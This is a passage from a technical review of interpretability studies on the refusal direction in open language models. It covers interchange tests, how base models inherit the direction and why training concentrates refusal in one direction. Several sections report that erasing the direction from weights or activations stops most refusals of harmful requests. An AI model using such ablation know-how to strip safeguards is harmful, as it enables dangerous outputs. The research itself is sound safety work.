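Differences in token position explain much of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues took their two directions from different tokens, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues took both from the last token before the reply. Reblitz-Richardson reported that in GPT-OSS-20B, a harm direction from the end of the user's message had a cosine of 0.16 with a refusal direction from a later token, but 0.98 when both came from the end of the message. The 0.98 is inflated because the two contrasts used overlapping sets of prompts.

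Even a comparison among only harmful requests may not separate refusal from harm. Rodríguez and colleagues computed the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests that a model refused with harmful requests that it answered. In Karne's data, the refused requests had much higher harm signals than the answered ones. In the two-entry example, if refused harmful requests average (6, 5) and answered ones average (3, 1), the difference is (3, 4), which still contains a large share of harm.

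High cosines also arise by chance more easily at the last token than elsewhere, because activations there vary along few directions, effectively about 15 in Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same pattern of variation, and one pair in twenty had a cosine above 0.41, so the much lower chance level for thousands of dimensions does not apply. The cosines that Rodríguez and colleagues report are probably high even by this standard, so the harm and refusal directions do seem to be similar by the time the model is about to reply. Changing one part of the input at a time is a better way to find out what refusal depends on than comparing cosines.

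### The interchange test in Olmo 3

Reblitz-Richardson used such an intervention to compare refusal with moral judgment. The comparison started from a moral subspace, a set of directions along which the model's activations differ between morally loaded and neutral text. For example, the morally loaded text might describe a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist, and the neutral text a driver who slows down for a traffic light. If refusal drew on everything the model represents about right and wrong, changes anywhere in this subspace should affect refusal.

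The test used 42 pairs of matched requests, such as one about keeping an employer's accounts honestly and one about misusing the money. Reblitz-Richardson ran the model on one request, copied in activations from the other, and measured the change just before the reply along both the refusal direction and a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activations within the 1, 3, 8 or 16 main directions of the moral subspace. Dividing the resulting change by the change from the full copy gives the share of the effect that those directions account for.

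| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

Copying more directions from the moral subspace kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Random directions had almost no effect on either. Copying a single harm direction, computed separately, produced 33 per cent of the effect on refusal, close to where the effect of the moral directions levelled off. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on harm and not on moral content more broadly.

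A small calculation shows how the levelling-off could arise. Let a request have four features: a for harm in the moral sense, b and c for other moral qualities such as unfairness and disloyalty, and d for something outside morality. Suppose that

$$\text{refusal} = a + 3d, \qquad \text{judgment} = a + b + c$$

and that the two requests in a pair differ by 1 in every feature. A full copy changes refusal by 4 and judgment by 3. Copying only a changes refusal by 1, or 25 per cent of the full effect. Adding b and then c leaves this at 25 per cent, while the share for judgment rises from 33 to 67 and then 100 per cent. Three quarters of what drives refusal lies in d, where no moral direction can reach it. In Olmo 3 the corresponding figure is 76 per cent.

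In the example, the harm direction carried a third of the effect on refusal, so two thirds came from something else. Part of that may come from aspects of harm that one direction cannot represent, and part from differences in topic or wording, since even matched requests cannot have identical text. The test shows fairly well that most of what drives refusal lies outside the moral subspace, but it does not identify what that is.

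Refusal may also depend slightly on moral content other than harm. In the first 23 pairs, copying the moral subspace changed the refusal measure by 0.028. Copying it with the harm direction removed still changed the measure by 0.013, about half as much. This change is smaller than the 0.024 that the experiment could reliably detect, but its confidence interval excludes zero.

The sample is small for this comparison. One measure of the gap between judgment and refusal was 0.21, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving it would take about 140 pairs. Olmo 3 also refused at most 17 per cent of even the most harmful requests in a graded set, too few to study changes in behaviour, so the measurements are of activity inside the model. Above all, one author ran the full causal test on one model, and no other team has repeated it.

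### Llama and Qwen

Smaller interchange tests in other models gave different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the moral subspace at layer 12 produced 85 per cent of the effect on refusal and 79 per cent of the effect on judgment. Copying the harm direction alone produced 59 per cent of the effect on refusal. So Llama's refusals appear to depend on moral content in general. Reblitz-Richardson checked whether a broader notion of harm could explain this, using four harm directions instead of one. The four harm directions covered 21 per cent of the moral directions that drove refusal, slightly less than the 24 per cent covered by four directions for positive and negative sentiment.

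The results depend on the layer tested. Copying a harmless twin's activations into Llama reduced the refusal signal at layers 8 to 14 but not at layer 16, which would have been too late for the test because refusal already seems to be determined by then. Olmo 3 was still responsive at layer 16, where the main test took place. At layer 12, the moral subspace carried 43 per cent of the effect on refusal in Olmo 3 and 53 per cent of the effect on judgment, a much weaker contrast between refusal and judgment. Llama and Olmo 3 still differ at the same depth, but less than the headline results suggest.

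In Qwen 2.5 7B, the moral subspace carried 54 per cent of the effect on refusal and the harm direction 38 per cent, so a single harm direction probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But 19 pairs are too few to show whether refusal draws on as much moral content as judgment does.

### Refusal in GPT-OSS and other reasoning models

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it replies, so whether it will refuse can still be unsettled at the end of the prompt. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by supplying the beginning of the reasoning. Given an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused in all seven cases. Given an argument that a harmful request was acceptable, it complied with six of ten requests that it otherwise refused, and with five of the same ten in a repeat. The results show that reasoning can change the outcome in both directions. However, the samples are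 tiny and the arguments came from the experimenter, so the results don't show how often the model's own reasoning changes the outcome.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found a similar dependence in four open reasoning models. When they fixed a piece of reasoning, refusal varied much less between attempts. In models trained on another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence could fully determine whether the model refused.

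The usual ablation works poorly in GPT-OSS, perhaps because the model writes out its reasoning. Once it has written "this request is not allowed", it can read those words back later, so the decision does not depend on one direction staying active throughout. Erasing a direction from the end of the prompt stopped only 4 per cent of refusals, and erasing one from the last token of the reasoning stopped none. Erasing a direction averaged over the whole reasoning stopped 88 per cent, but only by making the text incoherent. Ablation did increase compliance in the models Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, but it was less reliable than in ordinary chat models and damaged general abilities.

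What the refusal direction represents in GPT-OSS is uncertain. During the model's reasoning, the direction had a cosine of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace, which suggests a link with harm but doesn't show that refusal depends on it. Activity along the refusal direction fell as the supplied arguments for complying grew stronger, but activity along about one in five random directions changed as much. No one has yet run the interchange test on this model.

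### Moral judgment after ablation

Removing the direction and checking what else the model loses is a direct test of whether the direction represents refusal. Reblitz-Richardson removed it from the weights of three models and had the models judge 48 scenarios as right or wrong.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Moral judgments correct |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81% |
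| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60% |

When Reblitz-Richardson erased the refusal direction, Olmo 3 and Qwen stopped refusing altogether, and their judgment changed no more than it did when random directions were erased. In these models, the ability to recognise wrongdoing does not depend on the refusal direction. Llama still refused almost half the requests, but it lost seven correct answers out of 48, far more than with random directions. Erasing the direction at half strength worsened Llama's judgment without changing its refusal rate. Llama's refusal direction evidently carries some moral information as well, which fits the model's interchange result.

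In another experiment with Olmo 3, erasing the direction from the activations at layer 16 alone raised the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 62 to 78 per cent. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused, while its moral judgment stayed the same. This complicates the idea that the direction simply means "refuse". The choice of zero point may explain the mixed effect, since ablation would move a request that normally lies below zero towards refusal and one above zero away from it.

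The second premise therefore needs rewording. In several models, the direction is closer to a late signal for refusing than to a representation of harm, although it often carries some information about harm and, in Llama, some broader moral content. Ablating it may therefore remove the decision to refuse while the model still represents the request as harmful. Testing moral judgment on short scenarios only partly checks this, because these experiments did not ask the ablated models whether the requests they had just answered were dangerous. Even if a model recognised a request as dangerous, that would not show that it had the knowledge to answer it.

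## Whether the direction exists before safety training

The third premise of the override argument is that safety training created the refusal direction or strengthened it. If training strengthened it, the base model had already learned to refuse some requests, and post-training made it refuse more reliably. A thin override is more plausible in that case than if the base model had no such control and post-training had to build one, because training would have had less to change.

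A direction controls refusal only if harmful requests produce activity along it and that activity makes the model refuse. A base model could meet either condition without the other. Researchers who looked for the direction in base models often tested only one condition, which explains much of their disagreement.

### Activity along the direction in base models

Arditi and colleagues tested whether harmful requests activate the refusal direction in four base models. They took the direction from each model's chat version, ran the base and chat versions on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and measured the cosine similarity between the direction and the activations at each layer. In both versions, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the direction already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it for refusal.

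Arditi and colleagues neither erased nor added the direction in the base models, so their test doesn't show that these models use it to refuse. It may only show that they distinguish harmful text from harmless text. The team took the activations at a newline directly after the instruction and left out the marker tokens that normally come before the reply. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, activations at the end of a request mainly reflected whether it was harmful, and the refusal signal appeared at the last marker token. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that harmfulness could still be decoded at the end of the request in all 138 fine-tuned chat models it covers, including those that complied with most harmful requests. Two models can therefore both encode harmfulness at that point and still differ greatly in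 how often they refuse.

The example with one entry for harm and one for refusal also shows how a base model could pass the test without any refusal activity. Suppose that, just before the reply, a chat model's activations average (5, 8) on harmful requests and (1, 0) on harmless ones, so its refusal direction is (4, 8). The base model has the same harm values, but its refusal entry stays at zero, so its averages are (5, 0) and (1, 0). Their projections onto the chat model's direction are about 2.2 and 0.4. The harmful projection is five times as large only because the direction includes some harm.

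### Base models that already refuse

Some base models refuse harmful requests, although Arditi and colleagues assumed that they do not. An experiment that Du and colleagues later extended compared the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of the requests and the chat models 90 per cent.

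The same experiment tested whether the refusal direction affects base models' behaviour. Adding it raised their refusals of harmful requests above 88 per cent and made them refuse harmless requests too. The direction worked whether it came from the base model or the chat model. Erasing it from the base versions of Qwen and Gemma stopped nearly all of their refusals. The direction therefore seems to have controlled refusal in these two models before any chat training. This is the best evidence that safety training strengthens something already present.

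LLaMA 1 gave a different result. Adding the direction made the base model refuse, but erasing it did not stop the refusals the model produced without steering. In Vicuna, the chat version of LLaMA 1, erasing a direction computed from Vicuna's own activations stopped refusals, but erasing one computed from the base model's activations did not. The base model's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's gave long moral explanations. When steered with its own direction, the base model often said that it did not understand the request or was unable to help.

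Counting refusal phrases does not separate these two kinds of reply. People online often write "Sorry, I can't help with that" because they don't know the answer, so some of the 48 per cent may be admissions of ignorance. However, Du and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21 per cent of harmful requests but only 1 per cent of harmless ones. Its refusals therefore depended on the request, though harmful requests may also be the ones that people online most often say they cannot help with.

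### Directions that transfer only one way

Du and colleagues took directions from base models and tested them in post-trained models. They began with truthfulness, which is a useful comparison for refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction separating true from false statements was very similar before and after post-training. When used to classify statements in the Instruct model, a probe based on the base model's direction came within four percentage points of the accuracy of the Instruct model's own probe on all six datasets. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also switched the Instruct model's answers between "true" and "false" about as well as its own direction did.

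The refusal direction changed much more. In the Llama family, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the trained models' directions. The table shows how often each trained model refused before and after an intervention with its own direction or with the base model's. The "SFT only" row is for a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had supervised fine-tuning and no later training.

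| Trained model | Source of direction | Harmful requests refused, direction erased | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Itself | 98% → 1% | 0% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Base model | 98% → 95% | 0% → 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | Itself | 99% → 79% | 1% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | Base model | 99% → 99% | 1% → 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Itself | 98% → 0% | 2% → 75% |
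| Gemma 2 9B | Base model | 98% → 87% | 2% → 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Itself | 85% → 4% | 3% → 68% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base model | 85% → 13% | 3% → 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, and that the direction transfers well only from the trained model back to the base model. The evidence for that transfer comes from the earlier experiment. Both experiments used Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, so the choice of models cannot explain why the two teams' conclusions sound so different. In Gemma, the chat model's direction works in the base model, but the base model's direction hardly works in the chat model.

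The two-entry example can produce this pattern even if both models control refusal in the same way. Suppose each model refuses when the refusal entry reaches 4. Adding the chat model's direction, (4, 8), to a harmless request in the base model turns (1, 0) into (5, 8), so the base model refuses. The base model's own difference between harmful and harmless requests is (4, 0). Adding that difference to a harmless request in the chat model gives (5, 0), so the chat model does not refuse. Erasing the same difference from a harmful request in the chat model leaves (0, 8), so the chat model still refuses. Erasing the chat model's direction from that request instead leaves (0.8, −0.4), so the model no longer refuses.

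In this example, the base model would refuse if anything activated its refusal entry, but harmful requests don't. Training added only the connection between harm and refusal. The difference-in-means method misses the refusal entry in the base model because it finds what differs between two sets of prompts, and the entry is zero on both.

The example covers a single layer, whereas Du and colleagues erased directions at every layer. If a chat model's refusals depended entirely on its inherited harm direction, erasing that direction in the early layers would stop the refusal signal from forming. This may have happened in Qwen, where erasing the base model's direction cut refusals from 85 to 13 per cent but adding it caused relatively few refusals. Llama and Gemma kept refusing, so they probably had other signals of harm. Qwen's result therefore doesn't show whether the base model's direction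 is an early form of the refusal control or only part of its input.

### How much the methods explain

Differences in method may explain some of the failed transfers. Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length, while the earlier experiment adjusted the strength. A base model's direction might point the right way but be too short to cause refusals in a chat model. Length could therefore explain weak results from adding a direction, but not from erasing one, because erasing a direction has the same effect whatever its length.

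Prompt format is a more serious problem. In the truthfulness comparison, Du and colleagues extracted directions from the same plain statements in both models. For refusal, they gave the trained models their official chat templates and the base models a template chosen to produce good replies, which for the Llama base model consisted only of the labels "User" and "Assistant". The best direction in that model came from the fourth token before the reply, probably at or near the end of the request, while the best direction in the Instruct model came from the last token before the reply. If activity near the end of the request mainly reflects harm, the two directions may have low similarity partly because one represents harm and the other refusal.

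Differences in method may exaggerate the change in Llama, but they don't account for the change in Gemma. Both of Gemma's directions came from the last token and the same layer, and the two templates were nearly identical. Erasing the base model's direction still left Gemma refusing 87 per cent of harmful requests.

Another result from Du and colleagues suggests that the post-trained model's refusal direction isn't entirely new. When they copied activations carrying factual knowledge from the base model into the post-trained model, the post-trained model could nearly always use them. Copying from the post-trained model into the base model often failed, and they take this as a sign that post-training had developed new representations of knowledge. By the same reasoning, a refusal direction that post-training had created from scratch should have little effect in the base model, but the chat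 model's refusal direction works there. The comparison is loose, because copying a whole activation differs from adding one direction, but it favours the view that the base model's later layers can already turn activity along the direction into a refusal.

The SFT-only version of Llama also provides evidence for inheritance. The Tulu project trained it separately from Meta's Instruct model, starting from the same base model. Erasing the Tulu model's refusal direction from Meta's model reduced refusals from 98 to 36 per cent, and adding it made Meta's model refuse 98 per cent of harmless requests. If each team's training had built a control for refusal in an arbitrary part of the activation space, one team's direction would be unlikely to work so well in the other's model. The shared base model may have favoured one place for the control, but similar refusal phrases in the two sets of training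 data could also have led to similar directions.

### Following refusal through training

Reblitz-Richardson looked for a precursor of Olmo 3's refusal direction in the model's released checkpoints, which are versions saved at different points in training. In the base model, the difference between harmful and harmless requests had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the Instruct model's refusal direction. That is low, but only one in twenty random directions with a matching pattern of variation exceeded 0.070. Noise in the estimates can't explain the low similarity, because different halves of the prompts gave almost identical directions within each model.

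The precursor did not move closer to the Instruct model's refusal direction as pretraining went on. Across 13 late checkpoints, its similarity to that direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, while its similarity to its own final form rose from 0.93 to 1. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training largely built the refusal direction from only a weak precursor.

Olmo 3's moral subspace developed differently. Its directions were already very similar to their final pretraining form early on, with a cosine of 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the subspace's similarity to its earlier form to 0.757, and later stages left it there. That figure is a fairer comparison with the 0.155 for refusal than the 0.999 Reblitz-Richardson uses, though it is still far higher than 0.155. The moral directions also came from ordinary words,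 while the refusal direction came from the marker just before the reply. Post-training gives that marker its role in a conversation, so activations there would probably change a lot even if refusal did not.

The evidence for the weak precursor is less secure than the evidence that the final direction is different, because 0.155 would not stand out against the chance level of 0.41 for pairs of directions at the finished model's last token.

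A low cosine also doesn't show that training built a new control, because training could have made harmful requests activate an existing one much more strongly. In the two-entry example, the base model's difference, (4, 0), and the chat model's refusal direction, (4, 8), have a cosine of 0.45. If training had made harmful requests activate the refusal entry more strongly, giving a direction of (4, 25), the cosine would fall to 0.16, about the same as in Olmo 3. The base model's ability to refuse would be the same in both cases. Distinguishing a new control from a more active existing one would require intervening in the base model, but Reblitz-Richardson only measured how similar the precursor was to the final direction.

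Labunets intervened at each training stage of a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, which rarely refused harmful prompts until supervised fine-tuning. Erasing the base model's difference-in-means direction had almost no effect, while erasing the direction found after supervised fine-tuning reduced refusals. The directions found after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning were all closely aligned with the one in the final model. So a direction that affected refusals was present after the first stage of post-training, and later stages mostly kept it.

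We learn little from erasing a direction in a base model that hardly refuses, because there are almost no refusals to stop. The model might have no direction that controls refusal, or it might have one that harmful requests don't activate. Adding the final model's direction to the base model would help distinguish these possibilities, but Labunets tested only erasure. Labunets also notes that the released versions differ in their data, objectives and training histories, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one training stage.

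Although the direction barely changed after supervised fine-tuning, erasing it had a much larger effect in the later versions. Du and colleagues found a similar difference between two Llama models. Erasing the SFT-only model's own direction reduced its refusals only from 99 to 79 per cent, while erasing the Instruct model's left almost none. This may be because supervised fine-tuning produces refusals with a wide margin, so a model can lose part of the signal and still refuse. Later training for helpfulness might narrow that margin without moving the direction. If so, a refusal direction would first appear at one stage of training and become a single point of control at a later one.

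A different method also finds refusal features that seem to come from post-training. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns from two models at once, so researchers can identify features that one model has and the other lacks. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes four refusal-related features that appeared in a chat model but not in its base model. One responds to harmful content in the user's message, and another to sensitive content in general.

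These features complicate the idea that a base model already recognises harm and post-training only connects that recognition to refusal. Post-training may also teach the model to recognise harm specifically in a user's request, which matters little in ordinary web text. But a feature active only in the chat model could still act through later layers that are much the same in the base model. As with the checkpoint comparisons, finding new activity doesn't show that its effect on the output is new.

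### What pretraining contributes

Base models might refuse because they have read conversations with chatbots. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 both came out after ChatGPT, when its replies had begun to spread across the web. Qwen's developers have also said that they used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining data for Qwen 2, and that they added instruction data to it. If they did the same for Qwen 1.5, its base model had in effect received some assistant training. This would help explain why directions transfer well in Qwen and less well in LLaMA 1, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT.

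Chatbot text in the training data cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests without it. Pythia 12B, another base model trained on older text, refused 13 per cent when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when the prompt introduced a chat between a curious user and a helpful, polite AI assistant, although many of the refusals were claims of incompetence. A few sentences of context can therefore change a base model's refusal rate by far more than most base models differ from each other. A base model continues the kind of document its prompt resembles, and an assistant in such a document may well refuse a harmful request.

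Assistant text in pretraining does not guarantee that the later refusal direction will resemble a direction in the base model. Olmo 3's pretraining data included assistant text, but the precursor to its refusal direction was weak. Llama 3.1 also came after ChatGPT, and its base model's direction transferred poorly to the Instruct model. LLaMA 1 differs from Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 in capability and training methods as well as in the age of its data, so comparing them cannot show how much chatbot text matters.

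Experiments that change the pretraining data give clearer evidence that this data can affect safety. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes adding reflections on safety to pretraining text. Before any supervised fine-tuning, the models were given a test that tries to draw harmful continuations from base models. The ordinary model failed 9.89 per cent of the time, and two versions trained with the reflections failed 2.92 and 1.01 per cent. A developer can therefore teach some safe behaviour during pretraining, although these figures do not show whether the models used a refusal direction.

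Pretraining can also leave effects that a model's refusal rate doesn't reveal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* compares six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 1B. Each copy trained on another 500 million tokens from a different source, then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The copies matched after supervised fine-tuning but diverged with further training. DPO reduced refusals by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on ordinary web text but by 24.0 points in the copy trained on safety text. Reinforcement learning on a task about common divisors reduced refusals by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy.

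The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. Another copy of the model was trained on writing about norms and the proper behaviour of AI models. That writing contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so familiarity with refusal phrases doesn't seem to explain the difference. Practice at judging harmful answers may explain it, but the copy trained on safety text also refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous more often. It gained a broader tendency to refuse, which lasted through later training, rather than a better ability to tell which requests to refuse.

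The order of the data also mattered. DPO reduced refusals on one set of harmful requests by 2.6 points when the safety text came last, and by 12.7 points when 500 million tokens of web text followed it. The benefit of the safety text shrank as its share of pretraining fell, from 9.1 points when it equalled about 1 per cent of the earlier training data to about half a point when it equalled roughly 0.01 per cent. The effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens would therefore be small unless the developer added much more safety text.

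The experiment measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the copies had different refusal directions. It does show that two models can refuse equally often after supervised fine-tuning and still differ in how firmly training has established the refusals. A base model's refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of what the chat model inherits from it, and a low rate in a model such as OLMo 2 1B doesn't rule out inheritance.

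The third premise is safest if it claims only that post-training made harmful requests produce refusals more reliably, which happened in every model family with evidence from both stages. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, post-training did this partly by strengthening a refusal mechanism that the base model already used. In Llama 3.1 and the Olmo models, it made harmful requests activate a direction that is hard to find in the base model by comparing harmful and harmless prompts. Activating that direction might still have caused refusals in the base model. Researchers could test this in Olmo by adding the final refusal direction to the base model and to each later checkpoint, using the same prompt format throughout. If this made the base model refuse coherently, and random vectors of the same length did not, then post-training connected harmful requests to an existing mechanism. If refusals appeared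 only after supervised fine-tuning, post-training probably built the mechanism as well.

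## Why training might concentrate refusal in one direction

Post-training makes harmful requests produce activity along a refusal direction, but it is not obvious why one direction is so often enough to control refusal. Safety data covers fraud, weapons, hate speech and much else, and a model could have learned a separate signal for each. Labunets proposes that the wording of refusals explains this. Many training refusals open with the same words, such as "I'm sorry", and teaching a model to begin its replies to many different requests with the same word pushes its activations in the same direction each time.

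If this is right, a single refusal direction is partly a by-product of repetitive training data. Finding one would then be weak evidence that safety training changes little in the model, because the same training with more varied refusals would produce a refusal mechanism that is harder to remove.

### From a repeated word to a shared direction

A model chooses the first token of its reply using its final layer's activation at the end of the prompt. It takes the dot product of that activation with a stored output vector for every token in its vocabulary. The larger the dot product, the more probable the token.

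Supervised fine-tuning on a refusal penalises the model when it gives the refusal's first token, r, a low probability. The change in the activation that reduces this penalty fastest points along

$$w_r-\sum_k p_k\,w_k$$

where w_r is the output vector of r, and p_k is the probability that the model currently gives to token k. The activation moves towards the vector of the refusal word and away from the average vector of the words the model would otherwise have used.

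Suppose a response can open with only two words, "Sure" with the vector (1, 0) and "I" with the vector (0, 1). On a request about fraud, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "I" a probability of 0.1. If the training refusal begins with "I", the pull is (0, 1) − (0.9, 0.1) = (−0.9, 0.9). On a request about weapons, where "Sure" has a probability of 0.6, the pull is (−0.6, 0.6). Both pulls point the same way because both refusals begin with "I", even though the requests are about different subjects.

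Training adjusts the model's weights, which changes its activations. The middle layers have to produce whatever eventually moves the final activation towards a refusal's first word, such as "I", but their refusal direction need not resemble that word's output vector. This difference is important because some evidence rules out a direction for a single word. Wang found that removing a direction derived from English prompts also stops refusals in languages where refusals open with other words. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last layers to avoid selecting a single-word direction.

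### Measuring the concentration with stable rank

Labunets measures how widely a set of vectors spreads with a quantity called stable rank. The vectors form the rows of a matrix M, and the calculation splits their total squared length among perpendicular directions, chosen so that the first accounts for as much as possible. If those amounts are σ₁², σ₂² and so on, then

$$\mathrm{sr}(M)=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

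The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a total squared length of 20, of which 18 lies along the first axis and 2 along the second. Their stable rank is 20/18, or about 1.11. Their ordinary rank is 2 because they do not lie on one line, but a stable rank this close to 1 means that they almost do. Unlike the effective rank that Pan and colleagues used, stable rank does not depend on a chosen threshold.

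Labunets proves a simple result about the openings themselves. Write each training refusal as a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and zeros elsewhere. With N refusals, the total squared length is N. The columns are perpendicular to one another, and the amount in each is the number of refusals that begin with that token. The largest amount is therefore the count of the commonest opening, which gives

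$$\mathrm{sr}=\frac{N}{\text{count of the commonest opening}}=\frac{1}{\text{its share}}$$

If 80 per cent of refusals share an opening, the stable rank is 1/0.8 = 1.25, whether the remaining refusals all begin with one other word or with a hundred different ones. With eight equally common openings, the stable rank is 8. Adding rare openings changes it only if doing so reduces the share of the most common one.

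The gradient on an activation also depends on the words that training makes less likely, and these can be the same even when the refusals vary. Suppose the model begins every reply with "Sure" before training, and the training refusals have eight equally common openings. Each example then combines a step towards one of the eight with the same step away from "Sure". The stable rank of these steps is 16/9, or about 1.8, and it would stay below 2 with any number of openings. Varied refusals may therefore reduce the concentration without removing it, because every example still moves the model away from the same way of complying. Labunets found a similar ceiling in the last layer of OLMo 2 1B. Adding openings at first raised the stable rank of the gradients there, but the increase soon levelled off because the model's own predictions stayed the same.

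The refusal direction usually comes from the middle layers, so the effect also has to travel backwards through the network. A second theorem covers an idealised case in which one linear map carries every prompt's gradient from a later layer to an earlier one. The stable rank can then change by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the map's largest stretch to its smallest. If κ is 2, a stable rank of 8 stays between 2 and 32. The map that Labunets fitted to OLMo with 20 directions had a κ of about 15, which allows a factor of more than 200, so the theorem guarantees very little in practice. The direct measurements are more informative. When Labunets paired the same 80 harmful prompts with 1 to 16 openings, the gradients at layer 7 always had about twice the stable rank of those at layer 15, and both stable ranks rose with the number of openings.

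### Tests in OLMo 2 1B

Labunets compared the effect of a training step with the existing refusal direction. The test applied a tiny step to the finished Instruct model on the first token of a reply, recorded the change in the activation and then undid the step. The reply was either the model's own refusal, the model's answer after ablation, or random English words. Steps towards refusals moved the average activation along the refusal direction, and steps towards the other replies moved it the opposite way. At layer 7, the main axis of these changes had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. With 60 prompts, the stable rank could have been as high as 60, but it was about 1 to 3, both for the changes caused by refusals and for the harmful prompts' activations measured from the harmless average.

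This match is limited evidence about the direction's origin because the Instruct model already uses this direction to refuse. A training step that makes refusal more likely should therefore increase activity along it, however the direction arose. The random words raise the same problem, since training on them moved activations against the refusal direction even though they have little in common except that they are not refusals. Showing how the direction formed would require the same measurement during the supervised fine-tuning that first taught OLMo to refuse.

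Labunets also compared sets of harmful prompts whose refusals in a public dataset had between 1 and 16 different openings. In the sets with more openings, activations had higher stable rank and ablation weakened refusal slightly less. But OLMo's own refusals to these prompts were much less varied than those in the dataset. The higher rank may therefore come from the prompts themselves, since requests that get different kinds of refusal probably also differ in topic or style.

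A fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem by changing only the refusals. Labunets took 40 ordinary chemistry questions that the Instruct model did not refuse and trained separate copies of the model to refuse them with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. To compare copies with similar refusal rates, Labunets used the first saved version of each that refused at least 60 per cent of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had refusal activations of higher stable rank, and erasing a single difference-in-means direction stopped fewer of their refusals. During training, erasing the direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points in the copy with 8 openings and 37.5 points in the copy with 16.

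This is the best evidence for the mechanism, because the prompts were the same in every run. It doesn't show how the usual refusal direction originated, since the model already had one when the experiment began. Training with a stock opening may only have connected chemistry questions to that direction, while unfamiliar openings required something new.

Forty questions are also few enough for a model to memorise which opening belongs to which question. In a large dataset that assigns openings at random, the model can't predict the opening, so it does best by learning the same mixture of openings for every harmful request. A single direction could carry that mixture. If half the refusals pull towards (1, 0) and half towards (0, 1), regardless of the request, the pulls average out over many steps to (0.5, 0.5). Variety might then help only when the wording of a refusal depends on what the person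 asked.

In the fine-tuning runs, ablation was most effective around the time a copy first reached its highest refusal rate, and became less effective with further training. This fits the suggestion that supervised fine-tuning gives refusals a wide margin, which would help explain why ablation had less effect on the SFT versions of Llama and OLMo.

Labunets tested one small model with English prompts and calculated losses only on the first token. The derivation covers supervised training and does not extend directly to DPO or reinforcement learning. Labunets estimated each direction from the same prompts used to test it and did not try erasing several directions at once. A more widely spread refusal mechanism might therefore resist the standard ablation but fail if more directions were erased. Labunets doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence.

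### Safety training in the first few tokens

The emphasis on opening words follows earlier work on where in a reply safety training takes effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens. They found that when a model without safety training was made to begin its replies with a simple refusal phrase, it continued refusing and was about as safe as a safety-trained model. They also compared the token probabilities of safety-trained models with those of their counterparts without safety training, and found most of the KL divergence in the first few tokens.

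If a model has to change only the first few words of its reply, the only information it needs beforehand is whether to refuse, and a single dimension can represent that. One dimension would probably not be enough if safety depended on choosing safer words throughout a long answer.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why training stays shallow. A base model tends to continue a reply in the way it began. Suppose it gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, but each later word 0.95 once the refusal has begun. Training raises a token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the factor is 0.99 for the first word and only 0.05 for each later one. The paper proves that supervised fine-tuning and DPO therefore change mainly the early tokens and leave later probabilities close to the base model's. The argument also covers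 repeated training steps, because each step leaves the later tokens almost as predictable as before.

The theorem supports the fourth premise of the override argument, that training leaves the capacity for harmful answers in place. According to the theorem, once a model has begun a long enough harmful answer, it can continue it as well as the base model could. However, the theorem covers only output probabilities, and a model can continue a harmful answer fluently while getting the facts wrong.

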